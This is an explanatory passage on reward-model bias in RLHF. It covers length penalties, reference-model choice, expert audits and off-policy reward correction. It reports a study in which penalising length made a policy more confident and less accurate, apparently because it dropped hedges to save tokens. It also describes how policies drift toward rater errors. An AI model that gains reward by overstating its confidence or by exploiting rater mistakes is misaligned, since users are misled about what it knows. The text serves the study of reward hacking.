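Developers who know that raters overrate some feature, such as length, can subtract points for it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that such a penalty can replace one bias with another. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, with β = 0.02 and three strengths of length penalty, repeating each run four times.

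| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. A likely reason is that the model can save tokens by leaving out hedges.

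How much a length penalty changes confidence depends on the anchor. If length and confidence are jointly normal across the anchor's answers, a penalty of λ per unit of length changes average confidence by −(λ/β) · Cov(confidence, length). Penalising length therefore raises average confidence if the anchor's shorter answers tend to be more confident. A pool that wrote brief, blunt demonstrations could produce such an anchor.

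Lamparth and colleagues go further, proving that changing only the reference model can turn a successful correction into a harmful one, even when the reward model, the correction and the test data stay fixed. No score on the fixed test data can distinguish the two cases, even if it uses the true reward. They examined 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another. They recommend training or selecting answers with at least two reference models of different origins, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. For a shared rater pool, a natural choice would be one reference model from the pool and one from elsewhere. This requires at least one more training run, or a best-of-N test, which takes less compute.

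### Checks from outside the pool

None of these remedies reveals a mistake that every available rater makes, because the raters' labels alone can't show whether the raters are right. To find such a mistake, developers need experts or answers they can verify. They should check the trained policy's own answers, because training may have moved the policy toward mistakes that were rare in the comparisons.

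An expert audit can be fairly small. If 5 per cent of the answers that the pool approves are wrong, checking a random 1,000 of them would estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each because of cost, so even a modest audit would be a noticeable expense. Experts are also more useful for checking specific claims than for giving overall preferences, on which MultiPref's experts often disagreed.

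Verifiable answers are cheaper to reuse, and developers can train on them directly instead of relying on raters. But only some of what people ask has a verifiable answer. Question answering and classification made up about 18 per cent of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward data, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

### The case for sharing

Ouyang and colleagues stayed in close contact with one small team, so they could settle each unclear case once for both tasks. With two separate teams, they would need to discuss each case twice, and the teams might still reach different answers. The consistency of a single team matters a lot if the aim is to extend the researchers' own judgement.

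Reward models tend to be less accurate on answers unlike those they learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more comparisons of the same kind do not solve this if the reward model cannot represent human judgement perfectly everywhere. It therefore helps to gather comparisons on answers from the anchor that the penalty will use. This is a further argument for sharing the model but not the people, since the judges can be entirely different from those who wrote the demonstrations. Replacing the anchor after collecting the comparisons is riskier, because the new anchor may favour answers that nobody compared.

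Ackermann and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. If the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to give each of two answers, that comparison counts four times as much. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The reweighting makes the reward model match the raters' judgments more closely on the answers the policy now tends to produce, including where the raters are wrong.

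Whether close supervision is worth the loss of independence depends largely on β. Suppose again that a shared pool produces anchor and reward errors with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The resulting policy's average reward error is 0.6 + 1/β. If separate pools had unrelated errors, the average would be v/β, where v is the variance of the judges' errors. Separate pools therefore reduce the error only if v is below 1 + 0.6β. At β = 1, the separate judges' error variance could be up to 60 per cent higher than the shared pool's. That margin falls to 6 per cent at β = 0.1 and 1.2 per cent at InstructGPT's 0.02. If the anchor's errors were five times as large, the last two margins would rise to 30 and 6 per cent.

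Developers who use a weak penalty would therefore probably gain more from better judges and outside checks than from a separate team of writers.
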